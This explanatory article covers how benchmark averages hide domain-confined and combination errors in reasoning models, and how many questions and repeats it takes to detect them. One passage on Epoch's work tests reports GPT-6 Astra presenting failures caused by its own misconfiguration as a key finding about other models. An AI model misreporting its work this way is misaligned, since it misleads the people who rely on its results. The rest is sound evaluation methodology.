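# Why standard benchmarks can miss a reasoning model's errors in one domain or in combining correct judgements

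## What a benchmark score says and what it assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question has a reference answer, which counts as correct. A grader (a person, a short program or another language model) compares the model's answer with the reference answer. The aggregate score is the average of the results over all the questions, or over several benchmarks. Product announcements and league tables usually show this single number.

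GSM8K, for example, is a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. The model reads a problem and gives a short answer, and a program checks whether that answer exactly matches the reference answer. Each question is scored 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With n questions and results g₁ to gₙ, the benchmark score is (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n, so a model that gets 950 of 1,000 questions right scores 95%.

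Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded researchers who made grand promises about machine translation and object recognition, but it had trouble telling whether anyone had made progress. To compare systems and decide what to fund, it began to set concrete problems with public training data and score each system on data its builders had not seen. People now infer more from a high score, such as when a hospital, a flood office or a safety team concludes that it can rely on a model for one particular analysis.

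Most of the models in question are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Older language models would often do this if the user asked them to think step by step. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), most developers use rewards to strengthen reasoning that leads to success, and the reward can be for the final answer or for individual steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational thinking, then applied reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It then trained the model on a mixture of reasoning tasks and other material, and applied a second round of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful while refining its reasoning.

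Many older benchmarks no longer separate the top reasoning models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the familiar type as text-only, easy to grade and solvable by human experts within hours. It judges GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to be "clearly saturated" because the top models all score so high. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one GSM8K question, which is something of a trick question that people miss too. The article suggests that such lapses probably matter little in practice, because a model working on a larger task would tend to catch them. That may well be right for trick questions, but an error in a judgement that the larger task depends on is more worrying, since the later steps build on it.

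### Construct validity

Benchmarks resemble standardised school tests, a comparison that Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) also makes. Psychologists worked out long ago what can go wrong with such tests. Their central concept is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) uses mathematics to illustrate the difficulty. An evaluator can directly measure how accurately a model answers textbook questions on linear algebra. But "mathematical reasoning" is an abstraction, which the evaluator has to define before choosing tasks to stand in for it.

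In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how carefully benchmark makers do this. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A small language model, first checked against human labels on 50 of those papers, then screened out the ones that did not fit and left 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445, each of which presented a new benchmark or a substantial revision of an old one.

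Of the 445, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned notions that researchers dispute or cannot define clearly. Exact matching of answers was by far the most common scoring method, and 81.3% used it at least in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from readily available datasets.

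Of the benchmarks, 61.2% tested an ability made up of several smaller ones. If such a benchmark checks only the final answer, a wrong answer does not show which ability failed. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately. This helps to find a weak component, but it does not show whether a model that has all of them can combine them.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search also missed benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. But changing the percentages by a few points wouldn't alter the broad picture. The review judges GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but finds a problem when readers extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

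A statistical follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), also supports this. It compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities and the benchmarks captured them, two reasoning benchmarks should agree more closely with each other than with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. The rankings on one widely reported benchmark of social bias were closer to those on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Some of this may come from the choice of models, which ranged from very small to very large, since overall strength pushes every ranking in the same direction. Still, a buyer who sees a reasoning score of 94% has little reason to think it measures something separate from general strength, let alone the specific judgement the buyer needs.

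### Two kinds of error

An invented example shows the errors a model can still make despite a high benchmark score. A town lies on a river that is forecast to overflow at 18:00. The only road out runs through low ground and will flood at 16:00. Evacuating the town takes five hours, so people must start leaving by 11:00.

The answer depends on three sub-judgements, meaning partial conclusions that feed into the final one: when the river tops its bank, how much earlier the road floods, and how long the evacuation takes. Suppose a model misreads river forecasts. The forecast also gives 21:00 as the time of the highest water, and the model mistakes this for the time the river tops its bank. It reasons correctly from there, concludes that the road will flood at 19:00, and tells the town to start leaving by 14:00. The same model reads train timetables, dosing schedules and tide tables correctly.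 It has a domain-confined error, meaning a systematic error that appears in one narrow domain and hardly anywhere else. A handful of wrong answers about rivers would barely change an average over a thousand mixed questions.

Suppose a second model correctly answers, when asked separately, that the river tops its bank at 18:00, that the road floods two hours earlier, and that the evacuation takes five hours. Asked for the latest time to start the evacuation, it answers 13:00. It has subtracted the five hours from the time the river tops its bank and ignored the flooded road, so people due to leave in the last two hours would find the road under water. This is a combination error, which is a wrong final answer even though each sub-judgement is correct when asked separately. The model would get full marks on a test of the three facts.

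Both errors are easy to confuse with more familiar faults. An occasional slip, such as answering 13:00 once and 11:00 the other nineteen times, mostly disappears when the question is repeated, while a systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of question comes up. Evaluators can measure the difference by putting each question to a model several times. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a statistical method for this. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* splits the variation in results into inconsistency on the same question and differences between questions. The tested models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Their results were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table problem than at the same argument, but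 varied more from one table problem to another. The same average can therefore come from failing consistently on particular questions or from failing intermittently.

Missing knowledge is a different problem. A model without the forecast cannot know when the river will top its bank, and supplying the forecast fixes this. The first model in the example already had the forecast, so it did not have this problem.

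Small mistakes building up over many steps also don't explain either error. If a task takes a hundred independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole comes out right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). But the evacuation takes only three facts and two subtractions, and at the same rate all five would be right about 95% of the time, so there must be another explanation for a model that answers 13:00 every time.

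### From a high score to reliance

Someone who relies on a model for an analysis expects its error rate on similar cases to be low enough for the work. A benchmark score alone cannot establish that. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports an inference I only together with additional assumptions A. Even the most modest inference, from the test questions to further questions of the same sort, needs assumptions. It is enough, for instance, to assume that the questions are independent of the model (so it wasn't trained on them), that they are a random sample of the population in question, and that there are enough of them. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the share of correct answers on the fixed set, from generalized accuracy, the share expected across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark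 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A benchmark can be good enough to rank models but not to predict how often they will fail. ImageNet, the benchmark that set off the boom in image recognition, is an example. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures collected in the same way, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same.

For a reasoning model and a single analysis such as the evacuation, the step from "high score" to "reliable for this analysis" rests on six assumptions:

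1. The domain is in the test. The benchmark contains questions about river forecasts, in roughly the form in which a flood office meets them.
2. There are enough questions to show the failure rate that matters. If the office can accept one wrong deadline in a thousand, the test must be able to tell that rate from one in fifty.
3. A correct answer shows that the model made the judgement. It answered 11:00 because it took the river, the road and the length of the evacuation into account, and not by some route that happens to end at the same hour.
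4. Skill at the parts carries over to the whole. A model that reads forecasts, road levels and evacuation plans correctly will also draw the right conclusion from them together.
5. The reference answers and the grading are right. Whoever wrote the test worked out 11:00 correctly, and the grader accepts "eleven in the morning" and rejects 13:00.
6. The model tested is the model in use. The version, the settings and the surrounding software are the same in the flood office as they were in the test.

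*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), lists several ways a model can run in a degraded state. The provider may have compressed it to save computing power or changed a configuration, or the software that runs it may have a bug. Aggregate results can make such changes hard to detect. Reasoning models also have a reasoning effort setting, which governs how much they reason before answering. The guide advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider and all such settings.

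A strong assumption does not make up for a weak one. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane, who compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the inference may fail even though the others hold. Reynolds (2026) adds in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two steps can each have good evidence and still not connect, because the evidence concerns different things. One study might test a bare model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, while another might test memos that a search-assisted product drafts and a lawyer then corrects. Both are about "legal work", but the result of the first is not a premise of the second. Makers of legal research tools once advertised their products as free of invented content because of how they had built them. Researchers who later tested the tools found invented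 content in the responses to more than 17% of queries.

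## Errors confined to one domain: how averages hide them and how to find them

A model that misreads river forecasts would still score high on most benchmarks. Its score would depend mainly on how many of the questions are about rivers.

### What one weak domain does to an average

Suppose a benchmark has n questions from K domains, with nₖ of them from domain k, and the model answers a share aₖ of that domain's questions correctly. The aggregate score A is then a weighted average:

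A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K, where wₖ = nₖ / n

Suppose 10 of a test's 1,000 questions are about river forecasts, which gives that domain a weight of 0.01. A model with 95% accuracy in every domain scores 95%. If its accuracy on river forecasts falls by 70 points to 25%, its overall score falls by only 0.01 × 70 = 0.7 points, to 94.3%.

The random selection of test questions alone typically moves the score about that much from the model's true accuracy. This typical difference, called the standard error, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069, or 0.7 points. A model with no weak domain would therefore score 94.3% or lower about one time in six.

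Combining benchmarks dilutes the loss further. If this test is one of ten that count equally towards an index, the failure on rivers lowers the index by 0.07 percentage points. An update can also raise the test score while making the model unfit for the flood office. If the new version scores one percentage point higher on the other 990 questions but drops to 25% on rivers, the test score rises by about 0.3 points.

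The formula also shows how low a model's accuracy in one domain could be at a given overall score. If all the model's mistakes fall in domain k, its accuracy there is 1 − (1 − A) / wₖ. A model that scores 95% overall could therefore get only half the questions right in a domain that makes up 10% of the test, and none right in a domain that makes up 5%.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging before language models became popular, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). "Hidden stratification" means a class of images contains subgroups that nobody has labelled, and a model does much worse on some of them. One case was a program that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Most X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.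 Given one X-ray with a collapsed lung and one without, the program rated the first higher 87% of the time. That figure was 94% for patients who had a drain and 77% for those who didn't and so still needed a diagnosis.

### How uneven current models are

An average score is a fair summary if a model's mistakes are spread evenly across domains, but breakdowns by topic suggest that they often aren't. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, in which the overall score was 54% but topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%.

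A score for every topic would help, but long tables are hard to compare. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) therefore condenses the breakdown into one number, HARMONY, which measures how evenly a model's accuracy is spread across the parts of a benchmark.

To compute it, a program first sorts the questions into groups. It treats two questions as similar if the model's predicted probabilities for the answer text are similar, and it tries every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keeps the one that separates them best. It then calculates the model's accuracy aᵢ in each group and the overall mean μ. Each group receives a mass

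pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

where wᵢ is the group's share of the questions and b is a scale based on how much the groups typically differ. The masses add up to 1. A group whose accuracy is close to the mean keeps roughly its natural weight, while a group far from the mean gets almost none. HARMONY is the entropy of these masses, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k

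It equals 1 when all groups have the same mass and falls towards 0 when one group has nearly all of it.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi computed it for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that the benchmarks differed a lot. To test whether this affected scores, the team removed questions that closely resembled others, from 5% of the questions in very even benchmarks up to 50% in very uneven ones. Scores hardly changed on the even benchmarks but often shifted by more than chance would explain on the uneven ones, including PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Some difference is unsurprising, since the team removed a larger share of questions from the uneven benchmarks.

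Unevenness does not always decrease as models get bigger. In two model families (Gemma and OLMo) the larger models were more even, but in two others (Qwen and Llama) they were less even. These models picked the most probable answer option without writing out any reasoning, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

HARMONY would also miss the river error. Suppose ten groups of 99 questions each have an accuracy of 95%, and an eleventh group, with the 10 river questions, has 25%. HARMONY is then about 0.96, compared with 0.97 if the model were as good at rivers as at everything else. The river group has so little weight that its low accuracy barely changes the score. HARMONY can show that accuracy differs between a benchmark's larger parts, but small parts need a different method.

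*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) merges 54 benchmarks into BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions in 10 languages. A small language model tags each question with its subject, the skill it needs and whether it concerns a particular culture. The subject tags were right 87% of the time on a set of questions with known labels. The tags placed 65% of the English questions outside the subjects that their benchmark's makers had advertised. For instance, a benchmark for using software tools included questions that require knowledge of old basketball rosters.

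The team then tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 of the English questions. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) swapped order between Science and Art & Sports. Some of these swaps must be due to chance, because several models had similar scores. But models with nearly the same total also differed by subject. Among pairs within five points of each other overall, the median difference was 1.24 points in total score and 4.70 points by subject.

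Such differences can determine which model a buyer chooses. The team assembled a test for an English legal chatbot from legal questions that required reasoning and free-form answers, and the top model was different from the one on a general mix of subjects. Still, a difference of a few points between broad subjects is much smaller than a 70-point failure on river forecasts. A science score is itself an average over many narrower topics, so it can hide a narrow failure just as the total score can.

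The strongest current models are also uneven across domains. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, and has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A buyer who used the overall index to choose between them for programming would have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering.

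The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern in the next generation of models, using its own benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including law, chip design and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. This makes it less likely that the first result was a quirk of Epoch's choice of benchmarks.

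### High index scores and an employer's own work

In October 2026, Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks came from five areas, including graphic design, data center research and experiment planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

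In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average when Epoch graded their work by the standard it applies to its employees. They point out that a task completed to 65% is still a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the rest. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement.

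In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Setting up and running experiments is mostly coding, which GPT-6 Astra is good at. Noticing that a result comes from one's own mistake is a different skill, and few benchmarks test it.

By late October, according to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two were level on Epoch's tasks. Epoch ran the test again in November, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard.

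However, the number of tasks is small. If the 11 tasks in the October round count equally, each is worth about 9 points of a model's average, so one bad attempt could change the order of two models with close scores. The results are good evidence that a top score on the index does not guarantee acceptable work for a particular employer, but weaker evidence about which leading model is better at such work.

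### Whether general ability predicts the untested domains

There is a serious argument that buyers need not worry much about errors confined to one domain. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If one general ability explains all the scores, a model that leads on fifty benchmarks will probably also do well on another benchmark and at river forecasts.

Factor analysis offers some support for this. Psychologists developed this statistical method to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It estimates a few underlying factors that could produce the observed correlations. When applied to language models, it tends to find one dominant factor. This is consistent with Desai and colleagues' comparison of 53 models, which often ranked in much the same order on benchmarks for supposedly different abilities.

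Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined what that factor is, using results from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. It appears to be largely a stand-in for model size, which would explain why benchmarks agree so closely when a sample runs from tiny models to huge ones. Kearns built an alternative statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities and these abilities influence the scores, with some allowance for measurement error. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis did, and it predicted results on benchmarks outside the original data better than a method based on scaling laws, which are formulas relating performance to size.

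The second result partly supports the general-ability argument, since abilities estimated from some tests helped predict scores on others. But it concerns how well the method predicts scores across many models, while a flood office wants to know whether its one model is weak in a particular domain.

A high correlation across models can hide one model's weakness in a single domain. For example, suppose forty models have overall scores of 20%, 22%, 24% and so on up to 98%. Each gets the same score on river forecasts as it does overall, except the model with 96%, which gets only 26% on rivers. The correlation between overall and river scores is 0.89. An analyst who saw only that number would conclude that the overall score is an excellent guide to river forecasts, which is true for 39 of the 40 models.

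The correlation is also less useful once the buyer has narrowed the choice to a few top models, because much of it came from the difference between small and large models, and the small ones have been ruled out. The remaining differences are like those in BenchHub, where models with nearly equal total scores differed several times as much on individual subjects as in total score.

So general ability gives a sensible first guess. With no other information, the flood office should prefer a model that scores 96% to one that scores 60%, since that would usually be the better choice. But it can also test a model on a few dozen questions about river forecasts, which takes little effort compared with the harm of sending a town the wrong deadline. Medical schools likewise test the main specialties separately instead of relying on a general aptitude score alone, and a doctor who is hopeless at one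 of them will usually know to refer the patient.

### Finding weak domains that nobody listed

If someone suspects that a model is weak at river forecasts, testing for this is easy. Finding a weak domain that nobody suspected is harder. Researchers call this task slice discovery, where a slice is a subset of test questions that share a property.

To define it, write S(x) = 1 if question x belongs to a given slice and S(x) = 0 if it does not. The model underperforms on the slice if

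P(correct | S = 1) < P(correct | S = 0) − ε

where ε is the difference that the evaluator is willing to tolerate. Nobody has labelled the questions with S. A slice discovery method gets only the questions, the reference answers and the model's answers. It has to produce groups of questions such that each slice on which the model underperforms closely matches one of the groups.

The groups must also be coherent, meaning that a person can say what their questions have in common. Without this requirement, an evaluator could simply group all the questions that the model got wrong. That group would have an accuracy of zero, but it would not help the evaluator predict whether the model will get the next question right.

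*Domino: Discovering Systematic Errors with Cross-Modal Embeddings* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented an influential early method, designed mainly for image classifiers. Domino first converts each image into a list of numbers, using a model trained on pictures and their captions, so that a picture and a matching phrase get similar numbers. It then groups images by these numbers, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions together, so images in the same group look alike and tend to involve the same kind of mistake. Finally, it describes each group with the phrase whose numbers are closest to the group's.

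To test Domino, the team set up 1,235 cases in which they knew the weak slice in advance. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of cases. Because it still missed nearly two thirds of the slices, a search like this that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model has no weak domain.

A slice is useful only if someone understands it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this by showing 15 people 40 slices from two leading methods and asking them to guess which kinds of picture an object detection model handled badly. The methods helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but people had trouble using a set of pictures to describe the problem correctly. Similarly, someone who sees five misread forecasts may conclude that the model is bad at rivers, at tables, or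 at times after 18:00, and each would need a different fix.

Bohacek and colleagues apply the idea to language models and look for the groups inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal activity into many features. Ideally each feature responds to one concept, such as football or legal compliance, and a language model writes a short label for it. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the dictionary had more than 45,000 features.

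With these features, the method calculates two separate numbers for each concept. The first is coverage, which is how active the concept is over all the questions in a benchmark, divided by the average activity of all concepts there. A value of 1 means average coverage. The second is the model's performance on the concept:

performance = (m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + … + mₙsₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where mᵢ is the model's result on question i, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is how active the concept is in that question. Suppose that in a test of ten questions a river feature has an activity of 0.8 in one question, 0.2 in another and zero in the rest. The model fails the first and gets the other nine right. Its ordinary accuracy is 90%, but its performance on rivers is 0.2 / 1.0 = 20%.

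Reporting coverage alongside performance separates two situations that a plain score mixes up. If coverage is normal and performance is low, the model is weak in that domain. If coverage is close to zero, the benchmark barely tests the domain, so the performance figure is missing or rests on almost no evidence, and nobody knows how the model would do.

The team applied this to five small open-weight models, including a reasoning model from DeepSeek. A suite of ten common benchmarks did not cover 314 of the Llama model's concepts at all. One was labelled "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements", and another concerned explaining why the model needs more information. Both would matter to a company that wants a model to apply regulations. The team also found that compilers and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a well-known test of software engineering.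 This makes sense because its tasks come from twelve software projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool.

The concepts on which the Llama model did worst included politely refusing inappropriate requests, historical dates, cooking times, palindromes and the plus sign. Some of these match weaknesses that other researchers had already found, but the model probably doesn't have a general problem with plus signs. As Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge, a concept may get a low score because it tends to appear in the hardest questions. To tell whether the concept itself causes the errors, an evaluator would have to compare questions of similar difficulty with and without it.

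Their formal threshold also misses partial failures, because a concept counts as a gap in the model only if performance on it is below about 0.7%. If a model scored 25% on river forecasts, that would not count as a gap. An evaluator would do better to rank the concepts by performance and examine the lowest-ranked ones.

### False finds and missing questions

A search through thousands of slices will turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% everywhere, and an evaluator examines 1,000 separate slices of 10 questions each. The chance of at least three mistakes in a given slice is about 1.2%, so around 12 slices will show an accuracy of 70% or less even though the model has no weak domain. People shown these slices will probably find plausible explanations for several of them.

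Bohacek and colleagues checked the stability of their scores by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions. Performance on a concept typically varied by only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results therefore do not depend on a handful of questions, but they could still be flukes, because any two runs share most of their questions and so most of the same chance effects. When the team repeated the analysis with features from a different model, Google's Gemma 2, the broad themes were similar, but individual concepts did not match one to one.

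The more reliable check is to write new questions for the suspected slice and test the model again. In the example, a slice that looked bad by accident has about a 1.2% chance of looking equally bad on 10 new questions, while a model with a true accuracy of 25% there would almost certainly do badly again. (The next section covers how many questions and repeats an evaluator needs for less extreme differences.) New questions can also show whether the problem extends beyond the slice. If a search has found errors in forecasts laid out as tables, the evaluator can write some forecasts in plain sentences and see whether the model gets those wrong too.

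None of these methods can find a failure on questions that are not in the data. HARMONY and Domino both group existing examples, so if a benchmark has no river forecasts, no group will contain them. Sparse autoencoder features can reveal that a concept is missing from the benchmark, because they come from the model instead. But this works only if the model has a feature for the concept. A model that has never learned to distinguish the time a river tops its bank from the time of its highest water may have no such feature, and the flood office's deadline depends on that distinction. Someone who knows how forecasts work has to think of a question that tests it and write it.

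## How many questions and repeats it takes to see a narrow error

Ten correct answers out of ten are weak evidence that a model is reliable on questions about river forecasts. A model that fails on a fifth of all such questions would still get all ten right about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

### What a clean result rules out

Let p be the model's failure rate on questions of this kind. If the evaluator draws n questions independently, the chance that the model gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten questions, this chance drops to 5% when p is 26%. At any higher failure rate, ten out of ten would be even less likely, so 26% is the highest rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence. The general formula for this upper limit U is:

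(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The chance that this particular model's failure rate is below 26% also depends on what the evaluator already knew about the model, so it isn't necessarily 95%. An office that wants 99% confidence can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the limit after ten correct answers to 37%.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so U ≈ 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works well for more than about 30 questions.

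| Questions, all answered correctly | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 70 | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Drug safety researchers use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they can also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of one age group. If a model answers all 1,000 questions on a mixed benchmark correctly, and 10 of them are about rivers, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.3% for the whole benchmark but 26% for rivers.

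A flood office that can accept one wrong deadline in a thousand would need 2,995 correct answers in a row to support the claim that a model meets that standard. With one mistake, it would need about 4,740 questions. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies this reasoning in a rule for deciding when software may process documents automatically. The upper limit on the error rate must be below the tolerable rate, so observing no errors is not enough by itself.

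Clean results are still useful evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that critics go too far when they treat safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. On a test with 520 prompts, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would have about a 0.5% chance of a clean result, while a model with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate but hardly any evidence against the lower one.

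### Why targeting matters more than size

An evaluator can solve the same equation for n to find how many questions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 2%, this gives 149 questions if all of them are about river forecasts. Suppose the evaluator instead draws questions at random from a general pool in which 1% are about river forecasts. The chance that a question is about river forecasts and the model fails on it is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the evaluator needs about 15,000 questions.

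Those 15,000 questions include about 150 on rivers, the same number as in the targeted test. The other 14,850 don't help reveal the error and may well obscure it. If the model gets 5% of them wrong, the three or so river mistakes will be mixed in with roughly 740 others.

One mistake does not establish that a model is weak in a domain, since it makes mistakes elsewhere too. Suppose a search has found a domain where accuracy may be 85% instead of the usual 95%. On ten new questions, a model with 85% accuracy would make three or more mistakes only 18% of the time. On 100 new questions, the evaluator could count ten or more mistakes as evidence of a weakness. A model with 85% accuracy would make that many 94% of the time, and a model with 95% accuracy only 3% of the time. So ten questions can reveal a drop to 25% accuracy, but detecting a ten-point drop takes about a hundred.

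Failures can also cluster within a domain. For *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine GSM8K problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b had 82% of its failures when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

The team used this clustering to find failures faster. Their method starts with random versions of a problem, checks which names and numbers appear in the failures, draws those more often, and repeats. This oversampling would exaggerate the failure rate, so the final calculation gives less weight to versions drawn more often than they would be at random. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an equally precise estimate, but most reductions were far smaller. It also needs some failures to start from. The experiments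 covered only small models, and each result was a majority vote over several answers, which filters out occasional slips.

All these numbers assume independent questions. If an evaluator writes 150 river questions by changing the numbers in 15 templates, a model that fails on one version is more likely to fail on its siblings. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

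where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With ten questions per template and a correlation of just 0.1, the 150 questions are worth about 79 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but it shows why fifteen templates are a poor substitute for 150 different situations.

### Failures that recur and failures that come and go

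Two models can both get 2% of answers wrong in different ways. Model A always fails on the same 2% of questions and never on the rest, while Model B has a 2% chance of failing on each question.

Suppose an evaluator has ten river questions and asks each one 15 times. The evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing model B fail at least once, but only an 18% chance of seeing model A fail. The ten questions probably don't include one that model A fails on, and repeating them doesn't change that. With 150 different questions asked once each, the chance is 95% for both models.

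Asking more questions is the better way to find recurring failures, but repeats are needed to measure how often the model fails on a particular question. If it gets a question wrong 10% of the time, it takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also concludes that three or fewer attempts per prompt are too few to judge how reliably a model behaves safely.

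The two kinds of variation that NIST separates also determine how precise a score is. With N questions and R attempts at each, the variance of the score is

(B + W / R) / N

where B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between attempts at the same question. More repeats shrink only the second part, while more questions shrink both.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two parts by giving 99 programming problems to 16 models, with five attempts at each. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. The team used a setting that makes answers less random than usual, so repeats might help more at other settings. Repeats also make more sense when questions are expensive. If writing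 and checking a question costs as much as 100 answers, the team's formula gives about five attempts per question as the most precise use of the money.

In analytical work, many failures seem to recur. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that mortgage officers ask about bank statements, such as which deposits count as large. For each question and intended answer, it generated two sets of documents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to fail on the second set if it had failed on the first, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the ratio was 6.8. The paper attributes most of the errors to false beliefs, such as that all wire transfers are international. The ratios are high partly because some questions are harder than others, but either way the same failure often recurs with new documents.

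Models may even repeat the same wrong answer. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed paths in an image and listed eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, the two wrong lists were identical 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. A majority vote over several attempts would not fix such an error.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated attempts at a question. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are correct.

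If each attempt has an independent 95% chance of being right, pass@4 is 1 − 0.05⁴, or more than 99.99%, while pass^4 is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the model instead always fails the same 5% of questions and gets the rest right, both measures are 95%. A wide gap between them is a sign of intermittent failures.

Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a correct answer, such as a program that a test suite can check. A flood office given four different deadlines would not know which one to use, so pass^k is more relevant there.

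Evaluators usually run the model n times on a question, count the c correct answers and estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If a model gets five of six attempts right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain only correct answers, so its estimated pass^4 on that question is 33%.

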